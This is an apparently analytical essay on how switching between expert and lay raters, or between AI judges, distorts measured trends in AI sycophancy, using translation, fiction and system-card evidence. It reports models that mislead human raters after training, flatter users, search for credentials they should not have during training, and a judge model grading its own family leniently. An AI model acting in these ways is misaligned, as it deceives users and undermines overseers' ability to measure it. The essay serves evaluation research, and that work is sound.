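Suppose a physician gets 70% of yes-or-no questions right, and an AI whose errors are independent of the physician's gets 80% right. Both are right on 56% of questions and both are wrong on 6%, so when they agree, the physician is right 0.56 / 0.62 = 90% of the time. Now suppose that on a random half of the questions, the AI repeats the physician's opinion. It then agrees with 90% of the physician's right opinions and 60% of the wrong ones, so when they agree, the physician is right only 0.63 / 0.81 = 78% of the time. A physician who doesn't know about the sycophancy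 will still feel 90% sure of an answer the AI agrees with.

The AI systems in these experiments did not adjust their advice to please anyone, so the results show how professionals respond to agreement but not to flattery. A chatbot that also praises the user's judgement could be more persuasive, or its flattery could be so obvious that it arouses suspicion.

### Experts may receive more flattery

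Comparing experts and lay raters fairly also requires knowing how often models agree with each group. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) found that models agreed with users' wrong opinions 63.7% of the time on average. Describing the user as a beginner, intermediate or advanced changed the rate by no more than 4.4% for any model.

*A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy* (2026) argues that these descriptions were too weak to test authority. They conveyed competence but no formal position, and the researchers had assigned them to questions at random, so a novice in statistics might be asking about quantum computing. The 2026 paper instead used roles from first-year medical student to board-certified physician, and contends that models defer more to users in higher positions.

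Two further sources support this view. According to the review *Cross-modal bias in medical vision-language models*, presenting the user as a senior physician was the most effective way to make a model give up a correct answer in the medical test EchoBench. In *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026), models were generally more likely to change their answers to economics questions when the person objecting seemed to be an expert in the field. The effect varied by model, and in GPT-5.4 apparent expertise did not raise baseline sycophancy but made the model's tendency to yield rise more steeply with its uncertainty.

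If a model endorses experts' mistakes more often than laypeople's, that could cancel out the experts' better resistance. Suppose 100 laypeople and 100 physicians each hold a mistaken medical opinion, and a model endorses the opinions of 20 of the laypeople and 40 of the physicians. If half of those laypeople believe the endorsement, it misleads 10 of them. If only 30% of those physicians believe it, it misleads 12. In practice, physicians should hold fewer mistaken medical opinions, which would reduce their total. An evaluator who let each group chat freely with the model would see these effects mixed together.

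When experts write their own questions in an evaluation, a single mention of their profession could change the answers they receive. This effect matters less when raters judge other people's conversations, because everyone reads the same replies.

### Knowing about sycophancy is not protection

Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment also tested whether researchers could predict the effects of sycophancy. Participants faced decisions such as how much of $3 to give to a stranger. They first said which way they were leaning, and some then discussed the decision with a chatbot before making it. If the chatbot's support had pushed people further towards the choice they already favoured, the gap between those leaning towards a small gift and those leaning towards a large one would have grown. Conlon and Schwardmann call this polarisation.

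Of 249 researchers in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields, 84.7% correctly predicted that the chatbot would be sycophantic, but 82.3% also expected it to polarise people's decisions. Instead, across 30 kinds of decision, talking to the ordinary chatbot reduced the gap between people's choices by 0.22 standard deviations, or about a fifth. The chatbot mostly raised arguments for the side people already favoured, but it also seems to have given them enough new information to bring their choices closer together. Participants who used it made smaller errors on tasks with a correct answer.

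Senior researchers were about as likely as junior ones to expect polarisation. Those who expected it were right that sycophancy pushes in that direction, since the more sycophantic chatbot, unlike the ordinary one, did not bring people's choices closer together. But they wrongly expected this push to outweigh the useful information. No laypeople made predictions, so the survey can't show whether experts forecast better or worse than the public. Still, it is a reason to be cautious when experts estimate how much harm a flattering reply will do, rather than just identify it.

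Some participants in the experiment named flattery or sycophancy as a major concern about AI, but the ordinary chatbot influenced their choices about as much as everyone else's, with no detectable difference. The experiment used ordinary economic decisions, and sycophancy may well be more harmful in a family quarrel or a political argument.

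## Is the gap between experts and lay raters constant across models?

A developer can make years of crowd ratings comparable with new expert ratings by applying a single correction only if the gap between the two groups is the same for every model. Suppose physicians and crowdworkers judge the same answers from one model, and the crowdworkers accept 20 percentage points more of the wrong ones. If that gap held for every model, the developer could subtract 20 from every old score. But if the gap is 5 points for one model and 40 for another, this correction will be wrong for both.

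Research on machine translation and fiction allows a direct test of whether the gap is constant across models, because in both fields experts and lay raters have judged the same outputs from several systems.

### Crowdworkers and professional translators on the same scale

The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) holds an annual competition between translation systems. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) collected new ratings for translations from the 2020 competition. They chose ten sets of translations for each of two language pairs, most produced by machines and a few by people. Crowdworkers and professional translators scored the translations from 0 (nonsense) to 6 (perfect meaning and grammar), and both groups could see the surrounding document. For English to German, each segment of text received one rating from a pool of 276 crowdworkers and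 three from a pool of six professionals.

The table shows five of the ten English-to-German sets.

| Translation | Crowdworkers | Professionals | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best human translation | 5.31 | 5.16 | 0.15 |
| Second human translation | 5.20 | 4.90 | 0.30 |
| Human paraphrase | 5.04 | 4.32 | 0.72 |
| Best machine | 5.11 | 3.95 | 1.16 |
| Weakest machine | 4.85 | 3.32 | 1.53 |

The crowdworkers scored everything higher than the professionals did, but the difference was ten times as large for the weakest machine translation as for the best human translation. As a result, the crowd's scores across all ten sets had a range of 0.46 points, compared with 1.84 for the professionals. The crowdworkers probably overlooked many errors, which would inflate their scores most for the translations with the most errors.

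On average, the crowd's scores were 1.04 points higher than the professionals'. Subtracting 1.04 from every crowd score underrates the best human translation and still overrates the weakest machine translation. The human translation falls to 4.27, which is 0.89 points below the professionals' score for it, and the machine translation falls to 3.81, which is 0.49 points above theirs.

Stretching the scale works better. The professionals' range was four times as wide, so we could try:

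estimated professional score = 5.16 − 4 × (5.31 − crowd score)

This formula matches the professionals' scores for the best and worst translations because we chose its numbers to fit them. But it estimates 4.36 for the best machine translation and 4.08 for the human paraphrase, whereas the professionals gave them 3.95 and 4.32. The crowd ranked these two translations in the opposite order from the professionals, and any formula that turns higher crowd scores into higher estimates will keep the crowd's order.

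To produce the paraphrase, linguists rewrote an existing translation with different words and sentence structures. The professionals preferred it to every machine translation, but the crowd ranked it fifth. Freitag and colleagues think crowdworkers favour literal translations because they are easy to rate. Suppose the English source is "The minister dodged the question." A German sentence meaning "The minister avoided the question" matches it almost word for word. A German sentence meaning "The minister gave no real answer" may be just as good, but a rater has to understand both it and the source properly to see that.

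For Chinese to English, the gap was closer to constant across machines, but a constant correction could still misrank them. The crowd scored the eight machines between 0.94 and 1.13 points higher than the professionals did, a spread of 0.19 points. The professionals' own scores for those machines ranged only from 3.89 to 4.03, so an error of 0.19 points would be enough to put the worst machine first. The gap was also smaller for the two human translations, at about 0.75 points, so a correction based on machines would underrate the human translators.

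### The claim that machines had caught up with people

These differences mattered because researchers were using lay ratings to decide whether machines translated as well as people. In 2018, Hassan and colleagues claimed that machine translation of Chinese news into English had reached human parity. Other researchers soon found that professional translators could still see a difference that crowdworkers missed.

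The 2020 competition showed that crowdworkers' rankings can be misleading. WMT's own crowdworkers rated a human translation from Chinese below all eight machines that Freitag and colleagues later re-examined. They had compared each translation with another human translation instead of the Chinese original, which may partly explain the result. But when Freitag and colleagues asked crowdworkers to judge against the original, the crowdworkers still ranked a machine first and one of the two human translations seventh. Professionals ranked both human translations above every machine.

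The gap between machine and human translations widened further when another group of professionals marked every error using Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM). A major error usually counts for five points and a minor error for one. The best English-to-German machine translation system averaged 2.02 error points per segment, and the best human translation averaged 0.75. The two groups of professionals used different protocols and found different gaps, so expertise wasn't the only thing that affected the apparent gap.

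Machine translation has since improved, and professionals now sometimes prefer it to human translation. In *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026), professional translators who rated English-to-Japanese translations three at a time gave Gemini 2.5 Pro 83.2 out of 100 and a human translator 81.3. When they saw one translation at a time, Gemini led by 4.9 points instead of 1.9. *REBEAL* (2026), which uses data from WMT's MQM evaluations, also concludes that the human reference is no longer the best translation. The earlier claims of parity from crowd ratings were several years premature.

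WMT has changed its evaluations too. In 2025, it used Error Span Annotation, in which professional annotators mark errors and give each translation an overall score, for every language pair with a human evaluation except two, which used MQM (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*). For the 2026 competition, WMT (2026) announced a contrastive version, in which annotators see several translations of the same text together. According to *Pterodactyl* (2026), a paper on one of the competition's automatic scoring systems, this was the first time WMT had used the contrastive method, and its effect on the results was still unknown. Scores from 2020, 2025 and 2026 therefore come from different protocols as well as different raters.

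### Different lay raters need different corrections

A more recent comparison shows that the correction also depends on which non-experts did the rating. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (Popov, Negodin and colleagues, 2026) compared three groups who judged English-to-Russian translations from the 2024 competition: WMT's annotators, in-house assessors, and 13 professional linguists. The in-house assessors were native Russian speakers with advanced English, but they didn't need a relevant degree or translation experience.

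| Raters | Median time per translated segment | Errors marked per segment |
|---|---|---|
| WMT's annotators | 34 seconds | 0.65 |
| In-house assessors | 2.5 minutes | 3.34 |
| Professional linguists | 6.3 minutes | 4.66 |

All eight translations received higher scores from WMT's annotators than from the linguists, and lower scores from the in-house assessors, with gaps of 5 to 11 points out of 100 in both cases. A correction derived from one of these groups would move the other group's scores further from the linguists'.

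The linguists used a more detailed protocol, with separate scores for accuracy and fluency, so their training doesn't explain the whole difference. But the assessors marked five times as many errors as WMT's annotators under nearly the same protocol. Their extra time may matter more than their qualifications. An evaluator could therefore find a large gap between "lay" and "expert" raters that comes mostly from how much time and care the raters took.

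The linguists' separate scores for accuracy and fluency also make it harder to judge whether machine translation has reached parity with human translation. They rated two systems, Dubformer and Claude 3.5, above the human translation for accuracy, but rated the human translation highest for fluency. The overall winner depended on how the evaluators combined the scores.

### Trained writers and general readers

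Comparing expert and lay preferences in fiction can show whether the gap between the two groups stays the same across models. Fiction has no correct answers, though, so an expert who disagrees with a lay reader isn't correcting a mistake.

In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) recruited 28 writers from leading American creative writing programmes to write passages of up to 450 words in the style of well-known authors such as Margaret Atwood and Han Kang. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro did the same task with the same instructions and sample excerpts. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4o, training separate versions on the complete works of 30 living authors, and had each version write a passage.

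The same 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers from an online platform judged pairs of passages, one written by a human and one by AI, without knowing which was which. They chose the better-written passage in each pair and explained their choice. The writers never judged their own work.

The paper reports the results as odds ratios. If readers choose the AI passage in 60 of 100 comparisons, the odds of choosing it are 60/40 = 1.5, and the odds of choosing the human passage are 40/60 = 0.67. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of 2.25. When *p* is the share of comparisons that the AI wins:

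odds ratio = (p / (1 − p))²

A ratio of 1 means no preference, and a higher number favours the AI. Squaring makes the preferences look stronger than they were. A ratio of 5.42 corresponds to a win rate of 70%, which means readers chose the AI a little over twice as often as the human, not five times as often.

| AI passages | Trained writers | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted models | 0.13 (AI wins 27%) | 1.82 (AI wins 57%) |
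| Fine-tuned models | 1.87 (AI wins 58%) | 5.42 (AI wins 70%) |

General readers and trained writers disagreed about whether people or prompted models wrote better, and the win rates from their judgments differed by about 30 points. After fine-tuning, both groups preferred the AI's writing, and the gap narrowed to 12 points. The win rate had shifted by 13 points among general readers and 31 among trained writers.

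Assuming a constant gap would have led to the wrong conclusion. Subtracting the 30-point gap measured with prompted models from the general readers' 70% gives a prediction that trained writers would choose the fine-tuned AI 40% of the time, but they chose it 58% of the time.

Fine-tuning may not explain the entire change. The prompted passages came from three models and imitated 50 authors, while the fine-tuned ones came from GPT-4o alone and imitated 30. The researchers also used GPT-4o to correct grammar and awkward phrasing in the fine-tuned passages. The main point still holds, because both groups of readers saw the same passages in each condition and responded very differently to the change.

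### Did the gap disappear?

*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026), by two of the same researchers, seems to contradict this result. It reports that the gap in writing quality fell from 38.7 points to 6.7 after fine-tuning and was no longer statistically significant. The larger analysis found that general readers still favoured the AI significantly more than trained writers did (p < 0.0001).

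The two papers counted votes differently. Three trained writers and five lay readers judged each pair in the 2026 paper, which recorded only each group's majority choice, so a unanimous verdict counted the same as a narrow one. After fine-tuning, there were 90 pairs. The trained writers preferred the human passage in 34 of them and the lay readers in 28, a gap of six pairs, or 6.7 points. If we treat the two groups' verdicts as independent, a rough 95% interval for the gap runs from −7 to 21 points. That range includes both zero and the 12-point gap in the larger analysis, so the smaller study had too few verdicts to show whether the groups differed.

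Majority voting can also create a gap between groups with identical tastes if their panels differ in size. Suppose every reader in both groups independently chooses the AI 60% of the time. A panel of three will then choose it in about 65% of pairs, and a panel of five in about 68%.

The larger analysis used individual judgements from 516 general readers, with 21 judging each fine-tuned pair. This makes it much better at detecting a difference between the groups, but the 90 pairs still contained only 30 fine-tuned AI passages, one for each author. It is therefore fairly clear that a gap remained for these passages, but less clear that the gap would be 12 points for others. The papers also aren't independent evidence, since both appear to use the same trained writers' verdicts.

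### When the telltale signs disappear

The trained writers may have changed their minds so much more because they were more sensitive to signs of AI writing. Pangram, a program that estimates whether an AI wrote a text, classified 97% of the prompted passages as AI-written but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. With prompted models, the trained writers were much less likely to choose passages with high Pangram scores. When they judged style, their odds of choosing the AI passage fell by a factor of 6.3 from the lowest score to the highest. General readers' choices depended far less on these scores.

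Clichés were a modest part of the explanation. According to Chakrabarty and colleagues, cliché density accounted for 16.4% of the link between a passage's detection score and the trained writers' preferences, and the three stylistic features they measured accounted for only about a quarter of it in total. After fine-tuning, cliché density accounted for 1.3% of the link, which is indistinguishable from zero.

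The readers' written reasons suggest another difference between the groups. Chakrabarty and Dhillon found that lay readers often praised a passage for flowing well or being easy to follow. One complained that the sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace were unbearably long, although Wallace was famous for long sentences. The trained writers more often discussed the narrator's perspective and quoted particular lines. Like the crowdworkers who preferred literal translations, the lay readers tended to favor text that was easy to process.

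Clichés are flaws in fiction, so the trained writers were right to penalise them. But an expert judging a medical answer may rely on signs that only tend to accompany errors, such as an outdated term or an oddly worded citation. If a later model stops producing those signs but still makes the errors, the expert loses some of their advantage over lay raters. Similarly, in the experiment by Wen and colleagues, the reading model stopped contradicting itself after training but still gave wrong answers.

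If the gap changes between models, a correction measured on one could be badly wrong for another. In the earlier example, the chest physician recognised 70% of errors and the lay rater 20%, which put their false positive rates 40 points apart (24% and 64%). Suppose a newer model writes more cleanly, so that the physician recognises only 35% of its errors and the lay rater 15%. If both still accept 80% of the errors they miss, their false positive rates rise to 52% and 68%, and the gap falls to 16 points. A developer who subtracted the old 40 points from the lay rater's 68% would estimate the physician's rate at 28% instead of 52%.

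This is an inference from the fiction results, and neither field has tested it on manipulation. Freitag and colleagues measured how people scored translations, not whether the systems had learned to influence them. The fine-tuned writing models learned from published books, not from readers' approval. The trained writers also kept some of their judgement when the obvious signs were gone, since they agreed with each other more about the quality of the fine-tuned pairs than the prompted ones (kappa of 0.67 versus 0.41).

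### What if developers train on expert approval?

Training a model on experts' ratings discourages the wrong answers that experts reject and rewards the ones they accept, so the errors that remain may mostly be ones that experts miss. Experts might eventually lose most of their advantage over lay raters on such a model, even though they were far better at judging earlier ones.

One reply is that better feedback leaves fewer errors, but both claims can be true at once. Suppose a model gives 100 wrong answers and experts catch 70 of them. The table shows two ways training could change this.

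| Situation | Wrong answers that experts catch | Wrong answers that experts miss | Experts' false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 70 | 30 | 30% |
| Training removes most of the errors that experts catch | 14 | 30 | 68% |
| Training also makes some errors harder to spot | 14 | 50 | 78% |

In the second row, the experts' false positive rate more than doubles, but the model has become safer because it gives 44 wrong answers instead of 100 and the experts accept no more of them than before. In the third row, the model also gives fewer wrong answers than it did originally, but the experts accept 50 of them instead of 30. The false positive rate rises in both cases, so an evaluator can't use it alone to tell a model that has become more accurate from one that has become more deceptive. The evaluator also needs to know how many wrong answers experts accept out of all the questions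 asked.

Lay feedback could easily be worse. If lay raters catch only 20 of the original 100 errors and training removes 16 of those, the same proportion as before, 84 wrong answers remain, and lay raters miss 80 of them. Experts would catch many of these 80, but patients who use the model without a physician might not.

No published experiment seems to have trained one model on experts' approval and another on lay raters' approval, then tested how often each misleads both groups. The closest evidence comes from replacing human judges with automatic ones. Some translation systems produce several candidates and submit the one that a quality-scoring program scores highest. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) warns that automatic rankings may be biased in favour of these systems, so the official ranking relies on human judgments. Optimising for a particular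 judge can raise that judge's scores more than it improves quality.

But the improvement can still be real. Direct Quality Optimization, a method from the *Proceedings of the Tenth Conference on Machine Translation*, trains a translation model using scores from a program that stands in for human preferences, and human evaluation confirmed that the translations got better. Wen and colleagues' experiment also somewhat supports the optimistic view, since rewarding models for correctness raised the false positive rate much less than rewarding them for approval did. Expert approval is usually closer to correctness than lay approval is, so it should carry less of this risk, but nobody has measured how much less.

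The risk depends partly on how many errors experts miss, and in translation they miss many. In *Beyond Prompts* (Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues, 2026), professional linguists independently marked errors in 600 English-to-Russian translations. On average, one linguist found 47% of the errors that another had marked, and 65% of the severe ones. Assessors without translation training found between 32% and 39% of the errors the linguists marked, and WMT's annotators found 12%. Some of the disagreement is probably about taste, especially over minor errors, but when a linguist misses 35% of severe errors, training on their ratings would leave many of a model's mistakes unpenalised.

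Hiring several experts for each answer would catch more errors. If two linguists each missed 35% of severe errors independently, both would miss only about 12%. However, a linguist is more likely to miss an error that another linguist has missed, so the true figure would be higher. Training on their combined ratings would still reward the errors they both miss.

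## How does a change of raters distort trends in measured manipulation and sycophancy?

If a developer replaces its raters between testing an older model and a newer one, the difference in results reflects the change in raters as well as the change in models, and the change in raters can have the larger effect. How this distorts the trend depends on whether the raters are targets, whose own mistakes are being measured, or detectors, who label what an answer contains.

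### When different people are the targets

In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, freelancers accepted 46.7% of a reading-comprehension model's wrong answers before RLHF and 70.2% afterwards. Suppose the two versions were successive models from one company, and that experts would have accepted half as many wrong answers from each. The experts' figures are invented, since the experiment had no second group of raters.

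| Wrong answers accepted | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Lay raters | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Experts (invented) | 23.4% | 35.1% |

The newer model misleads both lay raters and experts about one and a half times as often as the older one. But if the company used lay raters for the older model and experts for the newer one, its published rate would fall from 46.7% to 35.1%, and it could report in good faith that its models had become less misleading.

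With these lay figures, a switch to experts reverses the trend if experts accept fewer than about two thirds as many wrong answers as lay raters do. If they accept two thirds as many, the published series is flat. If they accept 80% as many, it rises 9.5 points, from 46.7% to 56.2%, whereas lay raters alone would have shown a rise of 23.5 points and experts alone 18.8. Switching from experts to lay raters exaggerates the increase instead. The series would then run from 23.4% to 70.2%, and the problem would seem to have tripled.

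These figures are all correct, but the 35.1% and the 70.2% measure different things. The 35.1% is how often the newer model misleads experts. If most of its users are members of the public, the 70.2% is probably a better guide to the harm it could do.

### When different people do the labelling

When raters are detectors, both groups are trying to measure one quantity, the true rate *p* at which a behaviour occurs. The rate they report is:

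measured rate = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

The first part of the sum is the real cases the raters catch, and the second is their false alarms. The lay raters in Chi and colleagues' study had a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 86% for endorsement, so their measured rate would be 0.14 + 0.46*p*. For simplicity, we can treat the trained raters' labels as true, so experts report *p*.

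Suppose 400 of every 1,000 replies endorse the user's view. Lay raters catch 240 of them and wrongly mark 84 of the other 600, so they report 32.4%. If only 100 replies endorse the user's view, lay raters catch 60 and wrongly mark 126 of the other 900, so they report 18.6%. The misses and false marks cancel out when the true rate is about 26%, so lay raters overstate lower rates and understate higher ones.

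The next table shows what a company would publish if lay raters labelled the older model's replies and experts labelled the newer model's. The true rates are invented.

| True rate of endorsement | Lay raters, older model | Experts, newer model | Published trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 40% | 32.4% | 40% | Rise |
| Stays at 10% | 18.6% | 10% | Fall |
| Falls from 40% to 32.4% | 32.4% | 32.4% | No change |
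| Falls from 40% to 35% | 32.4% | 35% | Rise |
| Rises from 10% to 15% | 18.6% | 15% | Fall |

Collecting more data wouldn't remove the false rise from 32.4% to 40%, and would only make the company more confident in it. With 1,000 replies from each model, the margin of error on the difference is about four percentage points, so the rise would already count as statistically significant.

In the study by Chi and colleagues, the true rates of the three endorsement behaviours probably lie on both sides of the 26% crossover. The AI judges that scored the full set found these behaviours in 19% to 40% of replies, with intensifying the writer's emotions the rarest. By the formula, lay raters would report the rarest behaviour in about 23% of replies and the most common in about 32%. A switch to experts could then show one form of endorsement falling and another rising, although the chatbot had not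 changed. This assumes that the same sensitivity and specificity apply to each behaviour, whereas Chi and colleagues calculated them for all three together.

The 95% interval for the lay raters' sensitivity is 42% to 75%, so the crossover could be anywhere from 19% to 36% even if the specificity is exactly right. If a model's true rate is 30%, lay raters might report anywhere from 22% to 32%, so we couldn't say in advance whether replacing them with experts would raise or lower the measured rate.

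Lay raters also understate real changes. In their formula, each extra percentage point of endorsement adds only 0.46 points to the measured rate. In the AI judges' ratings, replies written as a friend endorsed the writer's interpretation of events 13 points more often than those written as a therapist. Lay raters with these error rates would report a difference of about 6 points. If a company kept the same lay raters and their error rates didn't change, it would therefore get the direction of a trend right but understate its size by more than half.

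This matters most when an evaluator measures sycophancy as a difference between two conditions. In the first section's example, a model wrongly recommended surgery to 10% of patients who asked neutrally and 35% of those who said they were sure it would work. Suppose lay raters label the wrong recommendations with the same 60% sensitivity and 86% specificity. They would report 18.6% and 30.1%, a difference of 11.5 points instead of 25. The 0.14 in the formula cancels in the subtraction, so there is no crossover. Whatever the true difference, a switch to experts would make the model look more than twice as sycophantic.

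A new rater pool often comes with a new rule for combining verdicts, and the rule can matter as much as the raters. Chi and colleagues counted a case as real only if both trained raters marked it. Suppose two experts each mark endorsement in 40% of replies and have a kappa of 0.40. They would agree on 52% of replies by chance, so a kappa of 0.40 means they agree on about 71% and disagree on about 29%. Both experts then mark about 26% of replies, and at least one marks about 54%. Counting replies marked by either expert, instead of only those marked by both, would roughly double the measured rate.

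### Splitting a change between the model and the raters

A developer that has switched raters will want to know how much of the published change came from the model. Let L₁ and L₂ be the lay raters' results for the older and newer models, and let E₁ and E₂ be the experts' results. The published change is E₂ − L₁, and there are two ways to split it:

E₂ − L₁ = (E₂ − E₁) + (E₁ − L₁)

E₂ − L₁ = (L₂ − L₁) + (E₂ − L₂)

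The upper line uses expert ratings to measure the change in the model, and measures the gap between the two pools on the older model. The lower line uses lay ratings to measure the change in the model, and measures the gap on the newer one. The two lines give the same estimate of the model's change only if the gap is the same for both models, and evidence from translation and fiction suggests that it often isn't.

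The table applies both methods to three cases, with all figures in percentage points. The top row uses the invented expert figures from earlier, and the middle row supposes that endorsement really rises from 10% to 40%. The bottom row uses real results from the fiction experiment by Chakrabarty and colleagues, in which general readers and trained writers judged passages by two kinds of AI.

| Case | Published change | Pools compared on the older model | Pools compared on the newer model |
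|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted | −11.6 | Model +11.7, raters −23.3 | Model +23.5, raters −35.1 |
| Endorsement detected | +21.4 | Model +30.0, raters −8.6 | Model +13.8, raters +7.6 |
| AI passages preferred | +1 | Model +31, raters −30 | Model +13, raters −12 |

For endorsement, even the direction of the raters' effect depends on which model the two groups rate. Experts report less endorsement than lay raters on the older model, because most of the lay raters' marks are false alarms, but more on the newer model, because lay raters miss so many real cases. A developer could therefore truthfully claim either that the new raters lowered the figure or that they raised it.

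The fiction results show that this distortion can occur with real raters. Someone who had asked only general readers about the prompted models (57% preferred the AI) and only trained writers about the fine-tuned one (58%) would have concluded that fine-tuning made almost no difference. In fact, fine-tuning increased both groups' preference for the AI, which we know only because each group judged both kinds of passage.

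The two ways of splitting the change are equally correct, since one describes how the model changed for lay raters and the other how it changed for experts. Their average describes neither group. Ratios can help if experts always accept the same fraction of what lay raters accept. In the invented case of the wrong answers, we assumed that fraction was exactly half, so changing the model multiplies the acceptance rate by 1.5 and switching to experts halves it, whichever model we use for the comparison. In the fiction experiment, the trained writers' rate was 47% of the general readers' for the prompted models and 83% for the fine-tuned one, so a ratio would not have solved the problem.

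### Harder questions and hand-picked ones

Companies tend to hire experts when they start testing models on harder work, so the questions often change along with the raters. Suppose that 10% of a model's answers to easy questions and 30% of its answers to hard ones mislead lay raters. If hard questions make up 20% of the test, the overall rate is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 30% = 14%. If the company raises their share to 60%, the rate becomes 0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 30% = 22%, with no change in the model or the raters.

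A better model can also look worse. If a new version misleads lay raters with 8% of its answers to easy questions and 25% of its answers to hard ones, it has improved on both, but the measured average rises from the original model's 14% to 18.2% because the test is harder. If experts judge the harder test and accept half as many misleading answers as lay raters, the original model also gets a different score. The harder questions raise its average from 14% to 22%, and the experts' stricter judgments halve that to 11%, so the company sees a modest improvement in a model that hasn't changed. These figures are all invented.

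Sycophancy also depends on the kind of conversation. Chi and colleagues found that the chatbot endorsed people's views 0.31 standard deviations more when they were venting than when they asked for advice. Raising the share of venting posts from 50% to 80% would therefore raise average endorsement by about 0.09 standard deviations, almost half the effect of telling the chatbot to act as a close friend (0.21).

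Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of the same model, contains a real example of a change in task mix. A system card is a developer's report on how it tested a model. Anthropic used an automated classifier to find training episodes in which a model searched for or used credentials, such as passwords, that it should not have had. On a fixed set of tasks that earlier models had also trained on, the classifier flagged fewer than 0.01% of each model's episodes and none of Mythos 5.1's. Across Mythos 5.1's full training mix, which included newer tasks, it flagged 0.43% of episodes.

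Anyone who compared the 0.43% with the older models' rates would wrongly conclude that credential misuse had risen sharply. The fixed set avoids that mistake by giving every model the same tasks, but it could miss a real increase that only newer tasks bring out, because the older tasks may give a model little reason to look for a password. Some of Anthropic's computer-use tasks opened on a login screen without supplying the credentials, and training on them rewarded models for guessing.

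Test sets can also favour newer models because of how developers choose the questions. One test in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. OpenAI had attacker models write these prompts to defeat its earlier models, so it expected those models to do worse than Astra. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used in training, which shows that Astra's resistance extends beyond the attacks it trained on. But the prompts still target the earlier models' weaknesses rather than Astra's.

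A sycophancy test could have the same bias. Suppose two models are each sycophantic on 200 of 1,000 prompts, but the prompts on which one fails are unrelated to those on which the other fails. If an evaluator builds a test from the older model's 200 failures, the older model fails every prompt and the newer one fails about 40. Sycophancy seems to have fallen from 100% to 20%, although the two models are equally sycophantic on the full set. Anthropic reduces this kind of bias in a benchmark of hidden malicious instructions by leaving out models that attackers had targeted in the competitions that supplied the attacks.

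### When the same raters also train the model

A company that hires experts to evaluate its models may also use their ratings for training. The model's behaviour then changes at the same time as the measurement.

Suppose a chatbot endorses users' unfounded views in 40% of its replies. Experts notice 90% of these cases and raise no false alarms, so they report a rate of 36%. The company then trains the next model on their ratings. The new model rarely tells someone whose sister missed their birthday that she "clearly doesn't respect" them, but it may still suggest ways to cope with a sister who doesn't care, which endorses the same unfounded view less openly. If the true rate falls only to 35% and experts notice just 60% of the remaining cases, they report 21%, so the measured improvement is 15 points when the real one is 5.

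Keeping the same raters is not enough to protect a trend. The rater pool never changed in this example, but training the model changed the raters' sensitivity by removing the cases they found easiest to notice. If training had instead removed obvious and subtle endorsement equally, and the experts still noticed 90% of what remained, their 21% would mean the true rate had fallen to about 23%. We can't tell from their reports alone which of these happened.

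Wen and colleagues' programming experiment suggests how a training reward can come to resemble raters' judgments. Their reward, which checked only whether a program passed two easy tests, correlated with the student raters' verdicts at 0.59, almost as strongly as two students' verdicts on the same program correlated with each other (0.63). Actual correctness correlated with the verdicts at only 0.49, so the reward was a better predictor of the students' approval. However, critics found bugs in the experiment's code, which make it unclear whether realistic training would work the same way.

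OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update is the closest real case, since users' ratings contributed to its training and users' reactions then helped it pass the A/B tests. Software developer Simon Willison, who quoted OpenAI's account on his blog, thought the company's biggest mistake was trusting its automated evaluations and A/B tests over the expert testers who had doubts. If OpenAI had switched its main measure from user ratings to these testers' impressions that month, its results would have changed without any change to the model.

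Anthropic states that, except where marked, its alignment evaluations don't reuse the tooling, prompts or detailed scenarios from training. This makes it harder for a model to score well just by recognising the test, but it wouldn't help if the evaluation's judge missed the same kinds of flattery as the people or models that supplied the training feedback.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI disclose about their judges

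Anthropic uses AI to measure sycophancy. In the audit in the Mythos 5.1 card, Claude Mythos 5 and a variant with reduced safety training act as the user in about 4,100 sessions based on about 2,100 scenarios. Mythos 5 then scores the transcripts for several dozen behaviours, including sycophancy, which Anthropic defines as "unprompted excessive praise, agreement, or contrition". By this measure, Mythos 5.1 was less sycophantic than earlier models. Anthropic warns that the absolute scores partly reflect its choice of scenarios and are mainly useful for comparing models.

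The sycophancy scores therefore don't depend on whether Anthropic's human raters are laypeople or experts, but a change of AI judge could distort the trend in the same way. Suppose 20% of replies are sycophantic, and the old judge catches 80% of them while the new one catches 70%, with no false alarms from either. The reported rate falls from 16% to 14%, even though the true rate is still 20%.

A judge that is lenient towards its own family of models could distort the trend in measured sycophancy. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 graded transcripts slightly more leniently when told that Claude had written them, the first of its models to do so since Claude Opus 4.7. Mythos 5.1 was not the judge in its own audit. But if Anthropic used it to judge later models, and it recognised their style, measured sycophancy might fall even if the models' behaviour had not changed.

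Results from different cards by the same company don't necessarily form one series. In its June 2026 card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reported that sycophancy had "markedly improved" compared with Sonnet 4.6. The Mythos 5.1 card reported a further improvement over earlier models. Both comparisons can be correct, but we can't add the two improvements together unless the judges and scenarios were the same. For many other evaluations in the Mythos 5.1 card, Anthropic notes that older models' scores differ from those in previous cards because of "routine evaluation updates". A graph that used each model's original score would lose the up-to-date comparison these new scores provide.

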